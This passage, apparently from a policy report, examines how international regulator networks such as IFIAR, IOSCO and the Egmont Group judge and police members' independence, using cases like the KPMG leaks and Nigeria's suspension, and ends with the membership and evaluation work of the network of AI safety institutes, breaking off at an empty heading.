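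Conduct is much harder to score. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) examined 16 agencies in depth, scoring them on measures including how often people moved between politics and the agency, whether governments appointed party allies, and how much influence politicians had over the budget. It then applied fuzzy-set analysis, a method for small samples that looks for conditions, alone or in combination, that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. The study concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

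Hanretty and Koop covered more agencies in less detail. They collected the dates in office of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. From these they calculated how often a new chief executive arrived within six months of a change of government, and how often chief executives changed overall. They combined the two figures into one score, assuming that politicians have more influence over an agency whose head changes often or soon after the government does.

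Hanretty and Koop found little sign of subservience among the 26 people who had served for 12 years or more, even though obedience may also keep a head in office. The longest-serving, the head of Sweden's environment agency, had successfully opposed his own government's plan to dam a river.

They found that formal independence did predict actual independence after allowing for other differences between countries, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence (roughly the typical distance between an agency and the average) raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The rule of law had about twice that effect. They estimated that Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway, and also give its financial markets regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample, to make that regulator as independent as Germany's.

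This modest effect is somewhat fragile. When Hanretty and Koop counted new chief executives within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the link with formal independence fell just short of the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found a positive relationship, and an effect as small as the one Hanretty and Koop report would be very hard to detect among 16 agencies. The studies also measured conduct differently, and only Hanretty and Koop adjusted for the rule of law.

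Before that adjustment, the correlation between formal and actual independence across the 87 agencies was only 0.03. One likely reason is that governments write stronger guarantees where they need them more. Gilardi and Maggetti report that formal independence tends to be higher in countries with few veto players, meaning parties or institutions that can block a change of policy. Politicians in those countries can also punish or reward a regulator more easily, so agencies with strong statutes often have little other protection.

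A membership condition can therefore be useful for encouraging reform even if it is a poor way to judge applicants. Reviewers who know only what an applicant's statute says can predict very little about the applicant's conduct, especially if applicants come from countries with very different legal systems. But a government that strengthens the statute to gain membership can expect a modest improvement in the regulator's conduct.

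A third study found that stronger legal guarantees can go with more political influence. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) traced the party ties of about 700 senior appointees at more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries. Appointees with ties to a governing party made up 14 percent of the fifth of the sample with the weakest legal protection for agency leaders, and 35 percent of the fifth with the strongest. After adjustment for agency size, country and other factors, the estimated chance of such an appointment rose from 3 percent at the weakest level of protection to more than 25 percent at the strongest.

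Ennser-Jedenastik's explanation is that a minister who cannot give a regulator orders has more reason to put an ally in charge. This is compatible with what Hanretty and Koop found, because they measured how agency heads leave and Ennser-Jedenastik measured how they are appointed. A law that stops ministers from dismissing the head protects loyal and independent appointees alike. Party ties are an imperfect measure, though, since a party member may still make impartial decisions.

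Firms could respond to a membership test in a similar way. If practising auditors are barred from holding most seats on a board, the profession can lobby for the appointment of sympathetic lawyers or retired officials, who count as non-practitioners. None of these studies tests whether that happens.

### The evidence on independence from firms

Gilardi and Maggetti report that the regulators most independent of the firms they oversaw were those that took an active part in European networks of regulators. They suggest that these regulators gained expertise and information from their peers, as well as potential allies in disputes. This is the nearest thing to evidence that belonging to a network changes conduct. However, the sample is small, and the cause could run the other way, since a captured regulator may see little point in attending. The finding also concerns participation rather than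 passing an entry test.

They also argue that an agency cannot serve both politicians and firms, so one that depends heavily on politicians should be fairly independent of firms. If they are right, IFIAR loses little by admitting government ministries.

The evidence in Thatcher's *Regulation after delegation* is more mixed. Senior staff of European regulators had careers fairly separate from the businesses they regulated, and in some countries regulators and businesses were often in legal conflict. That suggests distance, but Thatcher found that regulators' relations with business were less clear than their relations with politicians.

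Even a regulator that is independent in practice may do its job badly. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had more than 2,500 staff, substantial powers, and independence on paper and in practice. Critics still blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis of 2008, and the government decided to break it up.

### Greece's dormant board

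In 2003, Greece created an oversight board for accounting and auditing, known by its Greek initials ELTE. *Transplanting Anglo-American accounting oversight boards to a diverse institutional context* (Caramanis, Dedoulis and Leventis, 2015) traces the board's first decade through parliamentary debates, laws, press reports and ten interviews. The interviewees included a former economy minister, the board's two successive chairmen and several partners in audit firms.

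Ministers presented the board as Greece's adoption of international practice after Enron. They also faced a problem at home, where a stock market crash in 1999 had led to allegations against senior politicians. The international audit firms supported the reform, while most of the resistance came from the largest local firm. The international firms may have supported it simply because it took power from a local rival, so support from the biggest firms does not necessarily show whether a reform is weak or strong.

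Caramanis and colleagues conclude that ELTE remained "essentially dormant" and brought no concrete improvement in the quality of financial reporting. They blame government control, inertia in the civil service and a political system in which parties reward supporters with public jobs. The reform had moved oversight away from the profession but left the board dependent on the state. They draw on the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell, who described democracies in which governments readily copy institutions from abroad, then neglect or obstruct them.

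This complicates the idea that a regulator controlled by politicians will at least be free of industry. A dormant board does firms no harm, even if no firm influences it. In a related example from Hanretty and Koop's data, the Greek government that took office in 2004 replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator.

A board like ELTE could do almost nothing and still meet an indicator that counts practitioners. IFIAR requires members to be responsible for recurring inspections, which is a better safeguard, but only if reviewers ask how many inspections the authority has carried out and what it found. They need to ask because an authority can easily document its legal responsibility for inspections even if it has never carried one out.

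The study has limits. One of its three authors served on ELTE's accounting arm from 2005 to 2007, although the other two conducted the interviews. Greece also went into a deep economic crisis during the period. Because the study covered only one board, it could not show that more independence from ministers would have made the board active. The same civil service might have kept an independent board short of staff and money.

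### The leaks to KPMG

The PCAOB, by contrast, inspected audit firms regularly and often criticised them. In September 2014 it reported deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected, or 46 percent, up from 34 percent the year before. KPMG made better inspection results a priority and began recruiting from the PCAOB's staff.

*In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, describes how KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. KPMG admitted the facts in the order. Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied its confidential list of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year and the criteria it used to choose them. He gave the list to his new superiors within weeks. Sweet later testified that one of them had told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

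Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's who led inspections at the PCAOB, hoped to follow him to KPMG. In May 2015 she sent him a confidential document. The SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2018) alleges that she then told the board's ethics staff she was withdrawing from all KPMG work to seek a job there. In June she told Sweet about a cancelled inspection, and in August she joined KPMG.

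In March 2016 another PCAOB inspections leader, Jeffrey Wada, learned that he had missed a promotion. Later that month he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients that the board planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its opinions on these audits, but staff had 45 days to finish assembling the files. Senior partners used that time to have colleagues review the files of seven banks and suggest changes.

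KPMG's results improved so much that the PCAOB singled out two of the bank audits as unusually good. After the PCAOB learned of the leak, it inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks. It found deficiencies in how KPMG had checked the allowances for bad loans in six of them, whereas the first round of inspections had produced no criticism related to the general allowance.

Wada passed on another list, with 47 names, in February 2017. The SEC's staff alleged that by then he too was looking for a job at KPMG. The scheme ended when Sweet warned a KPMG partner about a coming inspection and the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. The PCAOB's own controls had not caught any of the leaks in almost two years.

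KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB (2022) later fined the firm's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.

The criminal convictions were later overturned. After an appeals court held in a separate case that advance information about a regulator's plans was not government property, prosecutors conceded that their evidence did not meet the legal definition of fraud. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the court sent the cases of Wada and a senior KPMG partner back for dismissal in December 2023. Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that a judge also threw out the convictions of Holder, Sweet and two other KPMG partners.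 The dispute over property law does not cast doubt on the facts KPMG admitted.

### What IFIAR's test could have caught

The leaks came from inspectors who were leaving, or hoping to leave, for an audit firm. The two indicators in IFIAR's 2013 charter would not have revealed this problem, because they concern the regulator's governing body and funding. The charter's cooling-off period covers only moves from an audit firm to a regulator.

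IFIAR's voluntary Core Principles cover staff and their conflicts of interest, but a reviewer who checked the PCAOB's written rules against them would probably have been reassured. The PCAOB banned employees from disclosing confidential information, even after they left, and made them certify that they were complying. Holder's declaration to the ethics staff was the kind of step such rules require.

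A mandatory gap between inspecting a firm and working for it would have helped more. Sweet's list was valuable because he arrived at KPMG while that year's inspections were still under way, and after a year's wait much of it would have been out of date. Such a rule would not have stopped Wada from phoning a former colleague. It would also make inspectors harder to recruit, because they need auditing experience and fewer auditors would take the job if it kept them out of their profession afterwards.

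Reviewers who visited the PCAOB could have checked whether inspectors were able to open the records of firms they were not inspecting. The SEC's staff alleged that Wada took the 2016 list from an internal database of KPMG documents when he was no longer working on KPMG inspections. A network could also ask members to report each year how many inspectors had left for firms they inspected, which is one of the signs Gilardi and Maggetti use to judge actual independence. This figure would be easy to collect, though a high number would only be a reason to look further.

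Through the leaks, a few employees made the PCAOB's inspections of KPMG much less reliable for a time, and a foreign regulator relying on the results could not have known. But the leaks do not show that KPMG had captured the PCAOB. There is no sign that the board's leaders knew about them or treated the firm leniently, and once the board found out, it inspected other audits to replace the ones KPMG had been warned about.

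### Does independent inspection improve audits?

This is hard to answer partly because a fall in the share of deficient audits does not always mean that auditors are doing better work. KPMG's improvement in 2016 owed a good deal to advance warning. The PCAOB also selects audits using its own confidential analysis, so if it picked riskier audits one year, the deficiency rate could rise even though the firm's work had not changed.

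Even with better measures of audit quality, it would be hard to separate the effects of independence from those of inspection. When the PCAOB replaced the profession's system of peer review, auditors of listed companies got inspectors who were independent of them and backed by a public body with legal powers to demand documents and punish firms. Any of these changes could explain better audits after 2002, and so could the shock of Arthur Andersen's collapse.

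A researcher could compare audits in places that admitted PCAOB inspectors with audits in places that kept them out, as mainland China did for years. A difference would suggest that PCAOB inspections have an effect, but not that the inspectors' independence causes it. Inspectors with the same skills and powers might have done equally well while working for an accountants' institute.

A researcher trying to isolate the effect of independence would need a country where control of inspections moved from one body to another and little else changed. IFIAR's 2013 charter allowed for such cases, because a member could supervise a professional body's inspections instead of doing them itself. If the regulator later took over the inspections but kept the same inspectors, methods and penalties, any change in audit quality would be better evidence about the effect of independence. Hong Kong's 2019 reform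 does not isolate that effect, because the regulator gained inspections, disciplinary powers and new money together.

### What IOSCO's signing dates can show

The effects of IOSCO's agreement are easier to estimate because authorities signed it in different years. An economist can compare countries whose regulators have just signed with countries whose regulators will sign later. Suppose one country's regulator signs in 2006 and another's in 2010, and that between those years foreign investment grows by 12 percent in the first country and 5 percent in the second. The difference, 7 percentage points, is a first estimate of the effect of signing. The economist can repeat the comparison across many countries and dates, and can compare cross-border enforcement cases in the same way.

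The staggered dates help rule out worldwide events as explanations. A financial crisis or stock market boom affects early and late signatories alike, so its effects largely cancel out when the two groups are compared. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths if neither had signed. This is doubtful when a government changes several financial laws at once and the regulator signs soon afterwards, because investors may be responding to the other reforms. Checking whether the two groups were already diverging before the first signature would help detect this.

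If investment or enforcement did rise after signing, that would support testing for legal powers. A regulator must show that it can obtain and share records before it signs, and afterwards it can exchange them with every other signatory, so the signing date marks a change in what it can do. The date does not mark any change in independence from industry, which IOSCO does not screen for. The estimate is therefore an average over signatories that may differ in how close they are to the firms they oversee. Testing whether the effect was larger for more independent regulators would first require a good measure of their independence from firms.

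IFIAR's members also joined in different years, so a researcher could use their admission dates in the same way. But a new member may have changed its law, hired inspectors and started inspecting firms within a short period. IFIAR's Associate category could eventually help to separate the effects of these steps, because an Associate must already be independent but has not begun recurring inspections. If audits improved at that stage, recurring inspections could not be the cause, although auditors might be preparing for them. IFIAR currently lists no Associates.

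## What happens when a member loses its independence?

Networks can usually suspend or expel a member that no longer meets their conditions, but they seldom seem to do so because a member has lost its independence. In the clearest case, the Egmont Group suspended Nigeria's financial intelligence unit in 2017 and restored it in 2018 after Nigeria passed a new law. The unit had lacked independence from another government agency, not from banks. A network would find it much harder to discipline a member as important as the United States, where the House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB.

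### What the rules allow

Under the 2013 charter of IFIAR, a member's failure to keep meeting the membership criteria "may also lead to suspension and possible termination of membership". The charter had no rules on who should look for such a failure, what evidence they would need or how the member could reply. The officers had a duty to monitor the development of potential members but no similar duty towards existing ones.

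The charter was much firmer about unpaid fees. A member in arrears could not vote or sit on a working group, and members would hear about the debt at their next plenary meeting. The debtor could then lose its membership unless the others let it stay. A regulator that had come under audit firms' control would have kept its vote in the meantime. This may be partly because anyone can see whether a fee has arrived, whereas members could argue for years about whether a regulator is still independent.

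The charter had no special voting rule for suspensions, so members would presumably have needed consensus or 90 percent of the votes to suspend a member whose independence was in doubt, the same threshold as for admissions.

There do not seem to be any public reports of IFIAR suspending a member for losing its independence. Some members may still have lost it, since IFIAR has no scheduled re-check that would reveal a problem, and members may prefer to settle such matters privately. The charter that took effect in 2022 may also have changed the procedure, and the summary on IFIAR's website does not mention suspension.

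The procedure for removing a signatory from IOSCO's MMoU is more detailed. Any signatory can go to the Monitoring Group if it thinks another has become less willing or able to meet the agreement's terms. The group can recommend ways to encourage compliance, but the three chairs who decide on applications also decide what action to take. They must notify the signatory and hear its side. They can then end its participation or press it to comply. A removed signatory can ask for a review.

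This test is broader than the screening of applicants because it covers willingness to co-operate as well as the legal ability to do so. Suppose a securities commission has every power the MMoU requires but ignores foreign requests that concern the country's largest broker. It would pass the screening, but other signatories could complain that it was unwilling to co-operate, without having to prove that the broker controlled the commission. They would have no such complaint if the commission answered foreign requests promptly and was lenient with the broker only at home.

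### Nigeria's suspension from the Egmont Group

Nigeria created its financial intelligence unit in 2004 as part of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), an anti-corruption agency. According to the Nigerian law firm AELEX, the law named the EFCC itself as the country's financial intelligence unit. The Egmont Group accepted this arrangement at first, but in 2013 it expressed concern about the unit's autonomy.

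The arrangement affected other countries because financial intelligence units send one another confidential information about suspected money laundering. A foreign unit might share a person's bank records for analysis only. If the EFCC controlled the Nigerian unit, the foreign unit could not be sure that investigators would respect that limit.

The heads of the member units suspended Nigeria by consensus at a meeting in Macao in July 2017. The Egmont Group's *Co-Chairs' Statement* (2017) gives two grounds. Nigeria's unit had repeatedly failed to deal with concerns about how it protected confidential information, including material from abroad, and the legal basis for its independence from the EFCC was unclear. The suspension shut the unit out of all the group's events and activities until it fixed these problems.

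According to TheCable's *Buhari's anti-graft war suffers massive setback as Egmont Group suspends Nigeria*, the Egmont Group would expel Nigeria unless it gave its financial intelligence unit legal autonomy by January 2018. Nigeria would then have lost access to intelligence shared by more than 150 other members, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and found it harder to recover stolen money held abroad. President Muhammadu Buhari had made fighting corruption a central aim of his government, so expulsion would have embarrassed him as well as the unit.

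The January deadline passed without an expulsion. In February, *How expelling Nigeria from Egmont Group could effect you* (Ohwovoriole, 2018) reported that the Senate had passed a bill to make the unit autonomous, but that the group still planned to expel Nigeria at a March meeting in Buenos Aires. Instead, the suspension continued while the two chambers of the legislature agreed on a final text.

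After receiving the new law, the Egmont Group also inspected Nigeria's unit in person. In Realnews' *Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria* (2018), the chair of a House of Representatives committee describes a fact-finding mission in September 2018 that made an unscheduled visit to the unit's office in Abuja and inspected its facilities. Later that month, the heads of the member units met in Sydney and restored Nigeria's full rights, less than fifteen months after suspending it. They concluded that the legislative changes had addressed the problems, according to the Egmont Group's *Co-Chairs' Statement* (2018).

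The unit's director, Modibbo Hamman-Tukur, later told legislators that the group had attached conditions. He said the group wanted the unit to work closely with other government agencies against terrorism and financial crime, TheNigeriaLawyer reported. The group therefore objected to the EFCC's control over the unit but still wanted the two to co-operate.

This is better evidence that a network can change a country's law than the cases of Hong Kong and India. The group had expressed concern for four years while the unit stayed inside the EFCC, and the law followed soon after the suspension. Legislators also presented the law as a response to the group. But some of them may have wanted an autonomous unit anyway and found the suspension a convenient argument. It is also unclear how much the unit's conduct changed, because a surprise visit can show whether an office has its own premises and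 secure files but not whether its head still takes instructions from the EFCC.

The case is only indirect evidence about independence from industry. The EFCC investigates financial crime, and nothing in the group's statements suggests that banks had influenced the unit. A government can end one agency's control over another by passing a law and moving staff and files. An audit regulator whose inspectors were lenient because they hoped to work for the firms they inspected would be harder to fix, since a new law could not quickly change their habits or loyalties.

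The Egmont Group could accept a unit inside a larger body. At the meeting where it suspended Nigeria, it approved Germany's unit, which had just become part of the customs authority. Germany was already a member but needed this approval because its unit had been reorganised. A rule like this gives a network a clear occasion to check a member again without anyone accusing it of misconduct.

### Other suspensions and removals

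At their 2018 meeting in Sydney, the heads of the member units suspended El Salvador's unit because it still fell short of the group's principles on operational independence and autonomy. They acknowledged that it was trying to fix the problem through legislation, but decided that nobody could yet be sure of its independence. As in Nigeria's case, a bill that had not yet become law was not enough. They also warned that they might take further measures in July 2019.

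These two suspensions are somewhat at odds with Slaughter's doubt that officials would be willing to expel a foreign colleague. The Egmont Group described operational independence as one of the most pressing issues for members in trouble over compliance, so it had probably raised the subject with other members too. Its members may be stricter than most because they send one another sensitive intelligence and are harmed directly if a recipient cannot protect it. Suspension is also easier to support than expulsion because the suspended member can return.

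Networks of human rights bodies can act against members as well. GANHRI can lower an institution's grade from A to B, which takes away some of its speaking rights at the United Nations but does not exclude it completely. The threat of a downgrade may be enough to prompt change, as it perhaps was when reviewers put off renewing the Australian commission's A grade.

The International Ombudsman Institute, a network of more than 200 bodies that handle complaints against public authorities, went further. Its board revoked the membership of Russia's human rights commissioner for failing to comply with the institute's by-laws. Removal protects the network's reputation, but it probably puts little pressure on a government that does not value the membership.

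Russia's case also shows that a network can act quickly for reasons other than independence. Soon after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, IOSCO shut out Russia's central bank, a Russian industry association and the finance ministry of Belarus. In May its Board restricted how they could return to active membership. The by-laws did not provide for any of this, so a network can apparently get around its own rules when enough members want to, though few members would feel as strongly about a regulator that had grown too close to its audit firms.

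### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a plan to close the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, which already oversees it. The plan became part of a large tax and spending bill that the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The plan would have dismantled the PCAOB by the end of the 2026 fiscal year.

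Senate Republicans drafted a similar plan but wanted to stop the SEC from using its transaction fees to pay for the extra staff, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025) reported. The SEC would then have been responsible for inspecting audit firms but possibly without enough money to do it well.

Sixteen audit regulators in the European Union had agreements with the PCAOB to share information and carry out inspections. In a letter of 13 June, they warned that closing the PCAOB could halt inspections of auditors based in Europe and elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Regulators Sound Alarm Over Proposal to Close US Audit Board* (2025). Ho (2025), in *European Audit Regulators Warn*, also reported that the letter was about damage to international co-operation. The regulators would have had to rebuild their arrangements with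 a new American counterpart, however independent it was.

The plan failed because of a Senate procedural rule. The Senate can pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, but the "Byrd rule" bars them from containing provisions that have little to do with the budget. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the plan broke this rule. Flook (2025), in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*, explained that the plan would need 60 votes, which its supporters had almost no chance of getting. The decision was not about the PCAOB's independence or effectiveness, and IFIAR's rules played no part in it.

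No new bill to abolish the PCAOB seems to have attracted attention in 2026, but the board has changed course. In June its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The same month, the board proposed to drop some of the quality control rules it had adopted in 2024, including one that would have required the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

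In August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. But in November, Prickett (2026) reported in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* that the board had also created five specialist units to strengthen its investigations.

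### Would the United States still qualify?

The PCAOB almost certainly still meets the two indicators of independence in IFIAR's 2013 charter. Accounting firms pay some of the fees that fund it, according to the *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025), but under the charter this would matter only if the firms could use their payments to influence the board.

The changes of 2026 do not affect these indicators. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, lighter quality control rules are not capture merely because audit firms may welcome them. The board might have concluded that the outside experts would cost more than they were worth. Someone who suspected capture would need to find out who asked for the change, what evidence the board considered, and whether inspectors also became more lenient. The closure of the investor advocate's office is a reason to ask,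 because it leaves investors without a dedicated office inside the regulator.

If the SEC had taken over the PCAOB's work under the 2025 plan, it would probably have passed the independence test too. It is a government agency outside the control of the audit profession, and IFIAR already has securities regulators among its members. The SEC would have been more likely to fail the inspection condition, because it would have needed to keep recurring inspections going while it took over the PCAOB's staff, files and foreign agreements, perhaps on a smaller budget. If inspections had stopped for a year or two, IFIAR could have offered it Associate status, which is meant for regulators that have yet to start inspecting.

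IFIAR would also have had to decide whether the SEC was a new applicant or took the PCAOB's place, which the 2013 charter did not settle. If every member voted, six opponents could have kept the SEC out as a new applicant. As an existing member, the SEC would have needed only five allies to defeat a motion to suspend it, because the charter did not stop members from voting on their own suspension.

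### Could IFIAR act against its largest member?

IFIAR had the formal power to suspend any member, but it would have strong reasons not to suspend the United States. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies on the world's largest stock market, and other regulators want to know what it finds. The United States also holds one of the 16 seats on IFIAR's Board. If IFIAR suspended the United States, the remaining members would get much less out of their meetings.

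The United States might lose less than Nigeria, because the PCAOB has its own agreements with foreign regulators, and these would not automatically end if it left IFIAR. Nigeria was in a weaker position because it relied on the Egmont Group for intelligence from many countries, while most other members could manage without intelligence from Nigeria.

The European regulators' letter also suggests that members would be reluctant to exclude a regulator they depend on. The Europeans needed American help with inspections, so they argued for the PCAOB's survival and did not threaten to exclude its replacement. They would probably have been just as reluctant to exclude the PCAOB if audit firms had gained influence over it, since they would still have needed that help.

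Individual regulators could respond more gradually by repeating some American inspections, sending less confidential material to Washington, or asking for new safeguards in their agreements. The PCAOB's own sliding scale for relying on foreign regulators works similarly. But this is realistic only for regulators with enough inspectors of their own. A small authority that could not repeat the work would have to keep relying on American findings, even if it had begun to doubt them.

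## How does the network of AI safety institutes admit members today?

The network of AI safety institutes has the same ten members that launched it in November 2024. It does not appear to have published any admission criteria, voting rule or procedure for removing a member. The founders were mostly governments that had signed a political statement a few months earlier, and none of them had to show that its institute was independent of the companies whose models it would test.

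### From Seoul to San Diego

The United States and the United Kingdom announced the first AI institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The signatories welcomed the creation of government-backed institutions for AI safety and said they aimed to build a network "among key partners". They did not define "key partners", and a government could sign without having an institute, as Germany did.

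In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) named the initial members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy were no longer on the list, and Kenya had been added. The members met in San Francisco that November, with the American institute as the first chair.

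The members met again in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. On 9 December the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its British and American members had already dropped the word "safety" from their names. The UK also became Network Coordinator, a role it describes as helping to shape the members' scientific work, but nothing published gives the coordinator power over admissions.

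### Signature, invitation or test?

Nine of the ten members had signed the Seoul statement. Kenya had instead joined India, Nigeria and many others the following day in supporting a much wider declaration, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Most supporters of that declaration did not become members of the network, so Kenya was presumably invited, although there is no public account of who proposed it or why.

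Kenya joined the network because it wanted to use AI for development while limiting the risks, and to prevent fragmented rules that could hold back innovation, according to Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. It also valued the status. Kenya was the only African founding member, and its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, stressed its founding role, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The policy journal InterMEDIA describes the membership as part of a strategy to win positions on the bodies that shape international norms for AI. Thigo already sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. The other members probably had their own reasons to want Kenya in the network, since they were about to promise to work with countries at all levels of development.

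Germany and Italy take part only through the European Union, whose AI Office holds the EU's seat. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, attribute Germany's absence to its lack of an institute. That may be right, but the network did not require every member to have one. Shortly before the launch, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reported that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would set up an institute. France had only an evaluation programme run by two research bodies, and did not announce an institute until February 2025. EU membership cannot explain why Germany and Italy lack their own seats either, because France belongs to the EU and has one.

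In its announcement, the US invited experts from each member's AI safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". That wording is loose enough for members to decide case by case what qualifies; Kenya, for example, sent an ambassador.

Germany could soon show how the network admits a new member. On 8 June 2026, its National Security Council decided to create an institute, and the government announced it on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that joint statements with France and the United Kingdom point to German membership of the network. Germany does not seem to have joined yet. If it does, it will be the first new member since the launch, and existing members will have to decide whether it gets its own seat alongside the EU's, as France did.

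India also has an institute and is not a member, though it did not sign the Seoul statement that led to the network. The network planned to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, so a distant relationship with India's government probably doesn't explain why India is not a member. It would help to know whether India has ever asked to join.

China is a harder case. In late 2024 it had no official national institute, but Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, identified several Chinese bodies doing similar work, including the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab. They expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to admit the Chinese government. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and housed in the US standards agency NIST, has since described its aims in the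 network in political terms. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), they include countering "authoritarian influence" and advocating for US interests.

### What the mission statement requires

The members adopted the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) at the San Francisco launch. It describes them as "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks of advanced AI. It then lists four areas of work:

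- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing models, possibly including joint tests
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- inclusion of countries and partners from all regions

These are plans, each qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members do not promise to share any particular result, take part in a minimum number of tests or tell the others if their legal position changes. The statement does not mention conflicts of interest or independence from AI companies, so an institute controlled by a developer could sign it without contradicting it.

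Before the San Francisco meeting, the US government said that members would discuss governance there. Adan and colleagues noted that the network then had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making any other decision. They thought it was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body. CSIS said that the network's default was to decide by consensus and that members could opt in to particular projects.

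Members may have since agreed on more detailed terms and kept them private. If they still decide by consensus, a single government could block an applicant, whereas under IFIAR's 2013 charter it would take at least four opponents. Consensus would make removing a member even harder, because a member accused of losing its independence could veto its own suspension unless the others excluded it from the decision.

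### What members share

The first joint project was a test of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B. Technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the work, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, so if two institutes publish different scores for the same model, the gap may come from how they asked the questions. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, so the exercise did not require members to trust one another with a company's unreleased model.

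The members also agreed at the launch on six qualities of a good risk assessment, such as transparency and reproducibility. After the San Diego meeting, they published their points of agreement on testing. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, sets these out. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state what a test is for before they run it and report enough about their methods for others to repeat it.

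In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside organisations that test models (third-party evaluators) and covers tests in which software grades the answers.

Under the guidance, an evaluator first defines the ability it wants to measure, then looks for existing sets of suitable test questions. It should check whether the questions are too easy to distinguish between the best models and whether a model may have seen them in training. It then tries to bring out the model's full ability, for instance by rewording the prompts, and records each change. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect poor prompting. If another AI model marks the answers, the evaluator should compare a sample of that model's marks with human judgements.

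The guidance leaves out several subjects that matter for dangerous capabilities: attempts to break a model's safeguards, most of the special problems of testing AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and how to interpret results. The network plans further guidance, especially on agents.

In its own post, the Canadian institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material such as test questions about biological weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French institute's post recommends that evaluators with limited resources start with quick tests and run more thorough ones only where these find something.

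A government outside the network can read all of this, but it mainly misses the discussion beforehand, the joint exercises and a say in the text. That influence may be worth having, but members probably do not share it equally. The July guidance builds most notably on a NIST document, and NIST has said that the earlier points of agreement reflect many of CAISI's own efforts. Raustiala found a similar pattern among regulators.

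Much of the closer co-operation takes place under agreements between pairs of governments, so exclusion from the network is a smaller loss than it would be if the network were the main route for sharing confidential findings. The United States and the United Kingdom signed one such agreement in April 2024, before the network existed. Germany's new institute was already in contact with its French and British counterparts in August 2026, although it was not a member. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing companies' most sensitive information across the whole network, partly because some members might have weaker security and companies might then share less.

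An institute expelled today could therefore keep its most valuable contacts, as long as its partners still wanted to deal with it. It would lose some standing. That might matter more to Kenya, which takes pride in being a founding member, than to the United States. The threat of exclusion would be much weaker than the one Nigeria faced from the Egmont Group.

### Companies at the meetings

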